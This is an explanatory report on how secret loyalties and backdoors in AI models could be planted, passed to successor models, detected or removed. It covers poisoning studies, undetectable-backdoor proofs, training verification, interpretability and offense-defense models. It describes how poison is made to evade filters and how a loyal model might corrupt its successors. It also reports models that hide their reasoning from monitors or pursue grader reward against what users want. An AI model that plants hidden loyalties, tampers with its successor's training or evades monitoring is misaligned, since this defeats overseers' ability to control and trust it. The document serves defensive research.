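*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that a similar effect can pass between model families. Teacher models wrote short answers to everyday questions while instructed to favour a particular person, country or religion. Student models came to favour the same target even after the researchers removed every answer with a detectable reference to it from the training data. With a Gemma teacher and Ronald Reagan as the target, a Qwen student named Reagan in 96% of answers to questions about its favourites, a Llama student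 in 74%, and a newer Gemma student in only 6%. Students trained on clean data never named him.

A teacher can express an attitude more easily through the wording and emphasis of ordinary answers than through lists of numbers. Draganov and colleagues suspect that different models learn similar associations between patterns of wording and emphasis and well-known subjects, which would explain why the attitude can pass between unrelated models. They have not identified the patterns. The effect weakened but usually persisted even when another model had reworded every answer.

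The amount of poisoned data in a successor's training set also matters. Souly and colleagues found that a fixed number of poisoned documents was enough to plant a simple trigger, but in *Phantom Transfer* the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. Two thousand poisoned answers among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. If this also holds for much larger training runs, an old model that wrote only a small part of its successor's data might pass on little of its attitude, while a simple trigger in the same data could survive. Many of the experiments in *Phantom Transfer* used only data from the biased teacher, so they apply better to a company that trains new models largely on the output of old ones.

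### From a preference to a loyalty

Taken together, these experiments support some routes of inheritance much better than others.

| Route to the successor | What researchers have shown | What is still an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Later versions of an agent keep insecure instructions or tools, even after more evolution on clean tasks | An attacker can corrupt the improvement procedure itself, or make the corruption last for many dozens of generations |
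| Reused weights | Some backdoors survive further training, including safety training | They would survive everything a leading company does to its models |
| Reused training text | A similar small number of documents corrupts models of very different sizes | One planting would affect several generations of a company's models |
| Data from the old model | Preferences and some backdoors pass to students, sometimes in another model family | Complex goals pass in the same way |

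Davidson's scenario for Forethought, in which a secretly loyal model corrupts its own successors, requires more than any of these. No published experiment appears to have shown a secret loyalty surviving into an independently trained successor.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a narrow loyalty directly into models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each model encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action on behalf of one politician, but only if the user already held extreme views that favoured that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations that met this condition, in at most 2.5% of those where the user showed no such views, and in at most 1% of those where the politician was someone else.

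Lamerton and Roger used about 60,000 conversations to train even this narrow loyalty, whereas a simple backdoor that made the model answer a fixed phrase with a fixed sentence worked every time after fewer than 1,000. The difference may shrink with more capable models, which already know a great deal about prominent people and governments and about how a loyal agent would behave. The models they trained responded only to a certain kind of user and didn't look for other ways to help the politician. Lamerton and Roger also did not use these models to train successors.

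*Phantom Transfer* comes closest to filling this gap, because its students had different weights from the teacher and often came from a different developer. But the students inherited only a preference. A model that names the United Kingdom as its favourite country shows no sign of a plan to advance British interests or a disposition to pass the preference on. The researchers also chose what the teacher would write and trained the student on it, whereas in Davidson's scenario the model would have to arrange this itself, inside a company that was trying to stop it.

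Small chances of failure compound over repeated handovers, which worries advocates of proof but also makes an attacker's corruption less likely to survive. If each successor had a 90% chance of inheriting a planted loyalty intact, the loyalty would have about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of surviving ten handovers. A capable model might raise these odds by testing its successor and strengthening the loyalty where it had weakened, so results on passive inheritance may understate the danger from a model that acts deliberately.

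Researchers could test this with small models in a sealed environment. They would give one model a harmless loyalty to a chosen party, let it prepare part of the training data for a successor with fresh weights, and train a second successor on data from an honest model. A third, trained only on data neither model had touched, would be a control, like the students without a teacher in *Inherited or Learned?*. If only the first successor favoured the chosen party in situations its training data had not covered, it would have inherited the loyalty. Repeating the process for several generations would show whether the loyalty fades, holds steady or grows stronger.

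## Whether planted corruption can be found or removed

A defender has good reason to start with the training data, where poisoned examples are still separate documents that somebody can read and delete. After training, whatever the model learned from them is spread across billions of weights.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that companies record where and when they obtained each piece of training text, which model wrote any synthetic data, and every later change to the collection. Investigators who later find corruption can use these records to trace its source, though the records don't reveal which documents are poisoned. Knowing which model wrote the synthetic data is especially useful for a self-improving system, because subliminal learning works best when a model trains on its own output.

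Companies can also filter out suspicious text. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker has to place about 250,000 for 250 to get through. That is much more work, but those documents would still make up less than 0.001% of the text for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens. A filter that also wrongly rejected 1% of clean text would discard a trillion tokens.

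The 99.9% figure also assumes that the attacker hasn't designed the poison to get past the filter. Someone who has studied the filter may again need only 250 documents. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want companies to keep their filters secret, divide knowledge of them among several teams, and regularly insert known bad samples to check that nobody has weakened them. Filtering is easier when defenders know what they are looking for, such as insecure code, but the poisoned answers in *Phantom Transfer* evaded even filters whose designers knew exactly which person or country the attack favoured.

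### Rebuilding a compiler to check it

Clean data is little help if an intruder can alter it after screening or replace the finished model. A company can guard against this by requiring two people to approve changes and by storing a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the contents. Comparing hashes confirms that the model in use is the one the company approved, but not that the approved model was sound. Hashes are much less useful during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed fingerprint to check them against. Banerjee and Aarne suggest making training repeatable so that auditors can rerun it and compare the results.

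Software engineers already have a check of this kind for Thompson's corrupted compiler. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed it from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. In the simplest case, a supplier claims to have built a compiler's binary code, B, by having the compiler translate its own source, S. The defender finds an unrelated compiler, T, and uses it to translate S. The result, T(S), contains different instructions from B, because T translates in its own way. But it should do the same job, because it comes from the same source. The defender then uses T(S) to translate S once more. If the supplier's claim is true, the result should match B exactly:

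[T(S)](S) = B

If B contains Thompson's hidden rules, the two sides differ, because T never inserted those rules. Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small compiler with a planted attack, which the method exposed.

The compiler T can be slow or badly designed, but it must not contain hidden rules that affect this translation. *Certified Compilation based on Gödel Numbers* (Silva and Pereira, 2025) points out that the corruption may survive if both compilers are compromised. A defender can make this less likely by repeating the check with several unrelated compilers. The method also requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. A match shows only that the binary corresponds to the source, so people still have to read the source.

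### Repeating a training run

For a trained model, the counterpart of source code is the training data, the training program and the random numbers it uses. A defender could rerun the program on the same data and compare the weights, but even two uncorrupted runs rarely match exactly. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. With three significant digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each step rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 101. Different types of chip add in different orders, and the rounding differences build up during training.

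Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models to identical weights on three types of chip. They calculated at higher precision than they needed, rounded the results, and recorded which way the first chip rounded borderline cases so that the second could match it. If an auditor's run produces different weights from the original, the two sides can find the first step that differs by comparing fingerprints of the weights at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever part contains the difference, and so on. With 1,000 saved versions, this takes about ten comparisons. The largest model in these experiments had only 117 million weights. Cryptographic proofs of correct training would make a second run unnecessary, but they are far slower. One system cited in the paper took 22 minutes to prove a single training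 step on 16 inputs.

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent method that tolerates small differences. It compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates for the weights. The method first measures how much gradients vary between honest runs on different chips, then rejects any run that differs by more. In the paper's tests, it caught every instance of four kinds of cheating, such as skipping some of the data. An attacker in the tests who knew the limit and stayed within it never managed to change the model's behaviour as intended. The auditors replay only randomly chosen parts of the training, so the check adds just 14.3% to the computation.

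Replaying only part of a training run makes narrow tampering easier to miss. Suppose a run is divided into 100 stretches and auditors replay ten. They have about a 90% chance of catching someone who tampered with 20 stretches, but only a 10% chance if that person tampered with one. Su and colleagues compensate by requiring a deposit that a provider loses if caught cheating. This may deter a contractor who wants to save on computing costs, but not an attacker with far more to gain.

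Replaying the training also can't show that the data was clean, because repeating it exactly on poisoned data produces the same poisoned model. Wheeler's method for checking compilers has the same limitation with source code, but a compiler's source is short enough for people to read, unlike trillions of training tokens.

Part of the training data for a self-improving system may come from the previous model, which could then pass corruption to its successor as Thompson's compiler did. To apply Wheeler's method fully, a defender would have an unrelated model prepare that part of the data and then train a second successor on it. But the method relies on uncorrupted compilers preserving the meaning of the same source code, whereas two uncorrupted models can write quite different training data. The two successors would differ in many ways even without corruption, and the defender would have to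 work out which differences came from corruption. There would therefore be no exact equivalent of Wheeler's test, even with unlimited computing power and perfectly repeatable training.

### What testers can learn from behaviour

Testing a finished model works best against corruption that affects a large share of its answers. Sabotage that lowers its general ability, for example, shows up in ordinary benchmarks. A backdoor that responds to a password is much harder to find. A password of 20 random letters has about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, too many for testers to find it by guessing.

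Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are out of reach for every practical method of testing. They give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a program to approve or reject loans. The company secretly keeps a way to change any decision by making a tiny change to the application, such as altering the last digits of the amount, and sells this service to applicants. In their definition, the attacker ends up with a classifier h, whose answers are +1 or −1, and a secret key. The key lets the attacker turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which

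h(x′) = −h(x)

A backdoor in a classifier is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The first construction in "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" can add a backdoor to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if they do. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. Even testers who obtain some inputs that trigger the backdoor cannot make new ones. The proof assumes that signatures are hard to forge, as most computer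 security does, and it covers only testers who submit inputs and look at the answers. Someone who examined the classifier's code or weights might notice the signature check.

A 2025 exercise at Anthropic suggests that wider access to a model can help investigators find a hidden objective. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to do whatever it believed the automatic graders used in training would reward, even if users would not want it. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not. Four teams and one model are too few to estimate a success rate, and this objective affected many kinds of answer, which made it easier to notice than one triggered by a password. Researchers who planted narrow secret loyalties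 in models in 2026 likewise found them hard to detect by behavioural testing alone, but visible in the training data.

### Looking inside the model

A defender who has the weights can also study a model's internal activity as it runs. Banerjee and Aarne consider this more promising than testing behaviour alone, and cite work at Anthropic on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. In that work, a simple probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity) could detect when a model was about to misbehave, even though the probe had not been trained on examples of the trigger. But the researchers who planted those backdoors had not tried to hide them from a probe, and a careful attacker would.

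Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some cases such an attacker can succeed completely. Their second construction applies to a simple type of network whose first layer is made of random numbers. The attacker uses the agreed training program and honest data, but chooses the random numbers so that they hide a pattern. Anyone who could efficiently distinguish these numbers from truly random ones could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The backdoor therefore stays hidden even from a defender who has the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A similar construction works for random networks with one hidden layer.

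These are much simpler than the networks behind modern AI. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof requires knowing the random distribution that weights without a backdoor come from, which nobody can describe exactly for a large trained model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern image classifiers that defeated defences that examine the weights, but nobody has yet fully proved that backdoors in such networks can be undetectable. Other researchers have a construction that covers language models, but it relies on a cryptographic technique that is far too slow to use.

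Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended the theory to networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink distances too much. Their attacker knows a secret list of numbers, z, that can be added to any input x with almost no effect on the output:

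M(x + z) ≈ M(x)

In one demonstration, the attacker altered a picture of an ankle boot so that the network treated it as unusually similar to the original. This could help someone get a forbidden item past a screening system that recognises items by their similarity.

A defender can't solve this problem by studying the weights more closely. If the first layer compresses its input enough, the weights of honest and backdoored networks follow almost the same distribution, so even unlimited computing power would barely help to tell them apart. Honest networks of this type also have pairs of different inputs with nearly identical outputs. The attacker's only advantage is knowing how to find these pairs, which would take anyone else impractically long. By contrast, Bogdanov and colleagues note that one of the 2022 constructions gives its attacker no real advantage, because people without the key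 can efficiently find inputs that fool the network at least as well.

No one has proved that an attacker can hide a secret loyalty in a large language model this way. But in several of these constructions the attacker only needs to control the random numbers, which a company might not think to protect. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply them, or that several servers could generate them together so that no single server controls them. By the same reasoning, a company should not let an old model choose the random numbers for its successor's training.

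An attacker who can only poison data is in a weaker position. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who hide a trigger's rule only in the labels of training examples, which tell the model when to misbehave. The model has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn it too by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for this defender to learn.

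Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this argument. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem, both attacker and defender failed. But the defender needs examples that do and don't set off the backdoor, so the result is most useful after an incident has exposed some. It offers little help to a company that doesn't yet suspect anything, or against an insider who edits the weights directly.

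### What interpretability tools can do in late 2026

Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, once hoped to explain a model completely, which would be the nearest thing to reading its source code. In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had shifted its focus away from this aim over the previous year, because the company increasingly needs interpretability to catch and understand misbehaviour in its current models. The team now favours work likely to improve safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

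Tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text are making better progress. Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production, but its team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence. The need for them is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

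Anthropic's team also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including attacks by AI models on real computer systems. The team wants to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted and what influenced its decision. This is easier than searching for a secret loyalty, because the investigators know which behaviour they have to explain. An auditor without an incident to start from must decide what to look for among an enormous number of internal patterns, most of them harmless.

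### Removing a backdoor that nobody has found

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents methods that remove some backdoors without detecting them. The paper compares this to handwashing, an analogy it credits to Or Zamir. People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and washing does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. The numbers wrap around after reaching a maximum, like hours on a clock. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The u cancels out, leaving x + y. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³), so if the user repeats the process with different random numbers, the most common answer is almost certainly right.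 An attacker who rigged the program to fail for one particular pair of x and y would gain almost nothing, because the user would almost never submit that pair.

The same idea can work for a trained model if the right answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the true price of a house is roughly a fixed amount per room plus a fixed amount per square metre. The defender can then work out the price of a suspicious house from the model's estimates for randomly chosen houses, without using its estimate for the suspicious one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this works for patterns close to a linear or polynomial function. For some other patterns, including ones that depend on only a few features of the input, they can clean the whole model at once. The model has to be accurate on average, but the defender doesn't need to know anything about how an attacker may have altered it.

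An older approach adds random noise to copies of an input and takes the most common answer. This protects against an attacker who has rigged one exact input, but not against one who has also corrupted all the similar inputs. A newer method avoids this weakness by using inputs from across the whole range.

The method can protect a self-improving AI only if the AI's tasks have such a structure. Nobody knows a simple formula that relates a good training program for one successor to good programs for other, randomly chosen successors. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real systems. A little more training is not a dependable substitute, because the 2022 signature-based backdoors can survive it.

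Defenders who can neither find nor remove a suspected backdoor can still limit the damage. Banerjee and Aarne recommend AI control, which treats a model as possibly corrupt throughout its use. Companies would monitor the model's actions, isolate it from important systems and give it only narrow tasks. Customers could also have models from different developers check one another's work, much as Wheeler used an unrelated compiler to check a suspect one.

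### Looking for the beneficiary

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), bases its case for optimism on the fact that a secret loyalty has to benefit someone. Bad goals that an AI develops by accident could be almost anything, but an attacker plants a loyalty to a particular person, company or government, so defenders have something definite to look for. They could list the parties with the means and motive to corrupt a model, then test whether it treats any of them differently from similar parties not on the list. Testing 200 possible beneficiaries in 50 situations each, with a matched comparison every time, would take 20,000 conversations, which a company could easily automate.

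The same list could guide a search of the training data or the model's internal activity. It would help most against a broad loyalty, which could affect the model's behaviour in many situations. A model whose loyalty is triggered only by a password could pass all 20,000 tests, and so could a model that recognised them as tests. The list might also leave out the real beneficiary, particularly if whoever draws it up works for that beneficiary.

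The paper proposes a technical research programme and calls on AI developers and governments to support it. It argues that the threat can be addressed if researchers start now, but does not claim that existing defences are adequate. Much of the evidence above fits that assessment. Proofs that planted corruption can be undetectable cover only certain kinds of model and access, and defenders with the weights and training data have found some planted objectives. But those defenders knew there was something to find, which a company checking its next model usually would not know.

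## Whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage

A company that checks its next model without knowing whether anyone has tampered with it faces a familiar problem in computer security. According to an old saying in that field, the defender has to close every gap, while the attacker needs only one. Taken literally, the saying implies that a patient attacker will eventually corrupt any self-improving AI that is worth attacking.

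### One gap in two hundred

Simple arithmetic supports the saying. Suppose a company has 200 entry points, such as employee accounts, suppliers, data sources and pieces of outside software, and each has a 99% chance of holding against a determined attacker. If they hold or fail independently, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

To bring this below 1%, the company would have to cut the failure rate of each entry point from one in 100 to about one in 20,000.

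An attacker who finds a way in usually has more defences to beat. Someone who steals an employee's password may still have to get poisoned data past a filter, two reviewers and an audit of the finished model. If four independent layers each miss 20% of attacks, only 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, get past all four. A single defence that stops 99% of attacks lets through 1%, about six times as many.

The two calculations fit into one formula, which follows from those in *Defense in Depth* (2019). If an attacker has N independent chances to get in, and each has to pass n layers that fail with probability p, the chance of at least one breach is

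L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

With 200 entry points and four layers that each miss 20% of attacks, L is about 27%. A fifth layer lowers it to about 6% and a sixth to about 1%. The company could also use fewer, stronger layers, since two that each miss 4% stop as many attacks as four that each miss 20%.

Layers protect much less when they share a weakness. If there is a 5% chance that a single weakness defeats all four, the share of attacks that get through rises from 0.16% to about 5.2%, and adding more layers with the same weakness hardly lowers that share. An attacker who knows the weakness gets through every time. The Self-Improving Coding Agent's three reviewers, for example, all approved the same insecure instruction in the runs with Qwen.

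The figure of 87% also assumes that the attacker can try all 200 entry points without risk. Suppose that each failed attempt has a 5% chance of exposing the attacker, and that exposure ends the whole campaign. The attacker's chance of getting in first is then only

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

This turns the old saying around. The attacker has to stay hidden at every attempt, and the defender needs only one alarm to work.

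### Whether an alarm in one place helps everywhere

That calculation depends on an alarm at one entry point protecting the other 199. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds a mathematical model of this effect. The chance of a breach at one entry point is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds))

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach before either side uses AI, and h measures how much AI strengthens the attack. For the defender, d is the investment in AI, s measures how effective the defender's signals make that investment, and δ is the effectiveness that remains after the attacker adapts.

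As a made-up example, suppose q₀ is 20%, the defender's investment makes δds equal to 3, and the attacker does not use AI. The chance of a breach falls to about 6%. If the attacker then uses AI to double h, the chance rises to 11%. If the attacker also uses the AI to learn how to evade the defences, halving δ, it rises to 17%. Bono calls this loss of effectiveness the adversarial discount. Attackers gain more from learning to defeat a defence when a company relies on it more.

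If the company spreads the same effort over 200 entry points, and nothing it learns at one helps at another, the 3 in the example shrinks to 0.015. The chance of a breach at each entry point then goes back to almost 20%, even against an attacker without AI. If the company instead applies what it learns from every alarm at all its entry points, the chance stays at 6% however many there are. In Bono's model, full sharing cancels the advantage an attacker gets from having many places to try.

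Some campaigns become visible only when several organisations compare what they have seen. Sharing burdens the organisation that does it but benefits them all, so Bono expects companies to share too little and spend too much on private defences, though this is not a formal result of the model. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers and national security agencies can exchange information about threats.

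Bono also identifies an exception, which arises when an attacker corrupts a supplier. The corruption reaches the supplier's customers automatically, and shared alarms help only against whatever the attacker does next. A model that prepares training data for its successor is a supplier in this sense, so sharing alarms is weakest against the kind of corruption that self-improvement would spread.

### When both sides spend more

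AI makes it easier for everyone to look for flaws, and it isn't obvious whether this helps attackers or defenders more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that extra investment tends to favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero days, which are flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose a system has N flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the expected number of zero days is

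E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The table gives the results for a system with ten flaws when both sides spend the same amount. The last column, calculated from the same assumptions, is the chance that the attacker has at least one zero day.

| Effort on each side | Share of flaws the defender misses | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 | 99% |
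| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

When both sides search a little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker's stock of flaws grows. As both search more thoroughly, the defender leaves fewer flaws for the attacker to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with few troops leaves gaps in the line and one with enough troops can cover the whole line.

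The last column is less comforting than the third. If one flaw is enough for the attacker, the defender gains very little until it has found almost all the flaws. Finding 90% of them still leaves the attacker with a 90% chance of success. This is a good reason for a company to build several layers of defense as well as look for flaws.

The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that nobody adds new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the defender does better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely if both use similar AI tools. But a self-improving system keeps adding code. If each version adds ten flaws and the defender removes 90% of existing flaws before the next version, about one flaw always remains. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore say the defender's long-run advantage depends on finding flaws faster than new ones appear.

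Different organisations may also be at different stages. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the argument to organisations that are slow to upgrade their defences. A leading AI company might spend enough that further investment favours defence, yet depend on a benchmark or a software library from a small team whose users are still at the stage that favours attack.

### Whether an attacker can be as careful as the designers

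An attacker with a state's resources can hire people as skilled as the designers and plan for as long, but will find it much harder to test the plan. Designers can train a model, examine the result and try again, whereas an outsider who poisons public text cannot correct a mistake once training has begun. The outsider can test the attack on small models, but testing it on a replica of a leading company's full training run would take similar computing power and knowledge of the company's private methods.

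An attacker with access to the company's systems can study the filters and find out in advance what kinds of data will pass.

Audits raise the same problem. Davidson's research note for Forethought proposes exercises in which one team tries to plant a loyalty and another tries to detect it, partly to learn how much attackers gain by practising against the defenders' methods. If an audit catches 95% of corrupted models, an attacker who can run it privately on 100 different corrupted versions has a 99.4% chance of finding at least one that passes, assuming the results are independent. Davidson therefore suggests that companies may need to restrict knowledge of how their audits work.

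Even a well-rehearsed attack can fail for reasons outside the attacker's control. For example, the original prompt of the Darwin Gödel Machine happened to block a poisoned benchmark. An outsider can plan an attack as carefully as the designers plan the system but usually can't check the result as well, though a senior insider may be able to do both.

An attacker who wants lasting control of the system has the same difficulty as its designers in specifying what it should do in situations nobody has foreseen. Loyalty to a government, for example, could mean loyalty to its present leaders or to whoever replaces them. An attacker who only wants to cause harm doesn't have this difficulty.

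### Control or damage

The difficulty of the attack therefore depends on what the attacker wants and on whether a self-improving system keeps its goals. The table compares the four possibilities. Its entries are inferred from these two distinctions, and no experiment has tested the table as a whole.

| | The attacker wants control | The attacker wants only damage |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal preservation works** | A planted goal lasts as well as an honest one, so one early success may be enough | A planted harmful goal also lasts, but a system that keeps honest goals may repair other faults that get in its way |
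| **Goal preservation does not work** | The loyalty drifts along with every other goal, so the attacker has to keep renewing it | Sabotage remains easy, because the attacker only has to make an unreliable system worse |

Better goal preservation therefore helps whoever sets the goals first. The left-hand column is consistent with *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, which argues that an attacker who wants control needs alignment to work. The column also fits Lamerton and Roger's experiments, in which even a narrow loyalty required far more training data than a simple backdoor.

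The table is too simple if a secretly loyal model can instill the same loyalty in each successor, because the attacker's goal might then survive while the designers' goals drift. But to do this, the model has to interfere with the data, code, tests or reviews that shape the successor. A company can focus its monitoring there, provided the model has not already corrupted the monitors.

The right-hand column also needs qualifying, because sabotage that lowers a model's general ability shows up on benchmarks. Banerjee and Aarne also think states have little reason to sabotage AI at its current level. States have mostly used sabotage against military technology and critical infrastructure. Stuxnet, for example, attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton targeted industrial control systems. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to become a similar target as it becomes central to weapons and their development.

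### What the defender has that the attacker lacks

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that asking which side is ahead is probably not very useful, because the aim is to strengthen the defender either way. The company that builds a self-improving AI has some unusual ways to strengthen the defense.

The defender moves first, deciding before any attack which parts of itself the system may change, who may touch the training data and how many checks a new version must pass. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) studies a defender who chooses how much to invest in finding and repairing flaws, and an attacker who then responds. If finding or repairing flaws costs little enough compared with the loss from an attack, the defender's best choice is to invest until attacking is no longer worthwhile. This can deter an attacker even if some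 flaws remain, though deterrence is weaker against someone who hopes to control every later version.

The company can also move last. Davidson suggests that after a possible attack, it could train several passwords of its own into the model and then train them out, in the hope that this also removes a password it does not know about. Alternatively, it could train in a master password that overrides all the others and use it whenever the model runs. These are proposals for research, and success with known passwords would not guarantee success with an unknown one. In a self-improving system, training the next version also gives the attacker another chance.

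The defender also has the advantage of full access to the weights, the training data and the records of what the system has done, but this helps much less against an executive or engineer who has the same access.

A company can also choose a design with fewer places to attack. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, point out that engineers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure computer systems since the 1960s and 1970s. One is capability-based security, in which a program can use only the specific files and services it has been given. But an industry worth trillions of dollars already depends on less secure foundations. Peterson and colleagues compare the problem to a city full of buildings that could collapse in an earthquake, where owners reinforce each building when they renovate it. They fear that after a major attack, organisations will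 put even more effort into familiar methods that cannot work.

Someone building a new self-improvement process has more freedom than someone defending an old network. For example, the training code could give each agent access only to the files for its task. But the process would still run on ordinary chips and operating systems, so it would inherit any vulnerabilities they have.

Proof adds to this freedom because it can remove a whole class of flaws at once. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a defender who searches for flaws has to find nearly all of them. A proof that a program never reads outside its own memory rules out every flaw of that kind. Philipp's verified checkers stopped every false certificate, although the unverified tools around them had gaps. Proof and good design therefore help most when they leave an attacker few ways in. If they eliminated 150 of the 200 entry points in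 the earlier example, the chance that at least one of the remaining 50 fails would still be about 40%.

### How much security companies have

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, provides the best-known scale of an AI company's security. The scale has five levels, each defined by the attackers that a company at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers that the company could probably stop |
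|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable state agencies in their highest-priority operations |

The scale measures protection against theft. Limits on outgoing data can help a great deal against a thief, who has to get an enormous file of weights out of the company, whereas a saboteur may only have to get a few hundred documents in. Banerjee and Aarne note that no equivalent framework sets security levels for integrity, and recommend that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary guidance. They also want US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' defences by attacking them.

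Davidson describes three situations that could serve as a rough substitute. In the safest, a company audits its trained models, prevents anyone from swapping the model in use for another, and keeps tamper-proof records of all its training data. In the second, the company lacks those records and is much less secure. In the third, it also can't prevent a swap, so an attacker can skip data poisoning and install a separately trained model that no auditor has seen.

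In January 2026 Davidson suspected that leading companies were in this last situation. He thought they would probably have the full set of protections by the time an attack could be catastrophic, because AI would help build them. He thought this was less likely if superhuman AI arrived within a few years.

The companies' recent statements contain little that outsiders can compare with either scale. In a joint statement with OpenAI in December 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that both companies had tightened security around their most capable models, but they did not say which attackers the measures were meant to stop. RAND's third level includes insiders, and five months before the statement, OpenAI's agents had been able to read many of the company's stored secrets. That incident involved no stolen weights or corrupted model, but it makes it hard to assume OpenAI could have stopped a skilled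 insider at the time.

### The PHP emergency

Two events in late 2026 illustrate the balance between attackers and defenders. The first involved PHP, the programming language used by about 70% of websites. On October 21, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Several security flaws in the programming language PHP had existed for more than a decade. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, explains that researchers found these worrying bugs in 2024, but they remained unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 a team at Calif used AI to develop working attacks. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reports that a small group of maintainers had known about the problem since 2024.

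This exposes a gap in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, in which a flaw stops being dangerous once the defender finds it. PHP's defenders had found the problem but misjudged it, and better AI made that judgement out of date. A company that finds an oddity in a self-improving system and thinks it harmless may make the same mistake if it doesn't reassess the oddity when attackers' tools improve.

Defenders also had to race attackers to repair the flaws. According to Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, the PHP team released the repairs a day early because several people had revealed the flaws before the agreed date. The leaked reports were right about the severity but wrong about most details that would have helped people protect themselves. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon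 had recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the release. On the day of the release, people who ran servers had to work out whether they used PHP, where to get the new version and how to tell whether they had installed it.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale attacker activity began soon after the release and that many servers run outdated versions. Even so, Whittaker judges that a wave of mass hacking was largely averted. The defenders had an important advantage because the researchers who built the first working attacks told PHP's maintainers about them.

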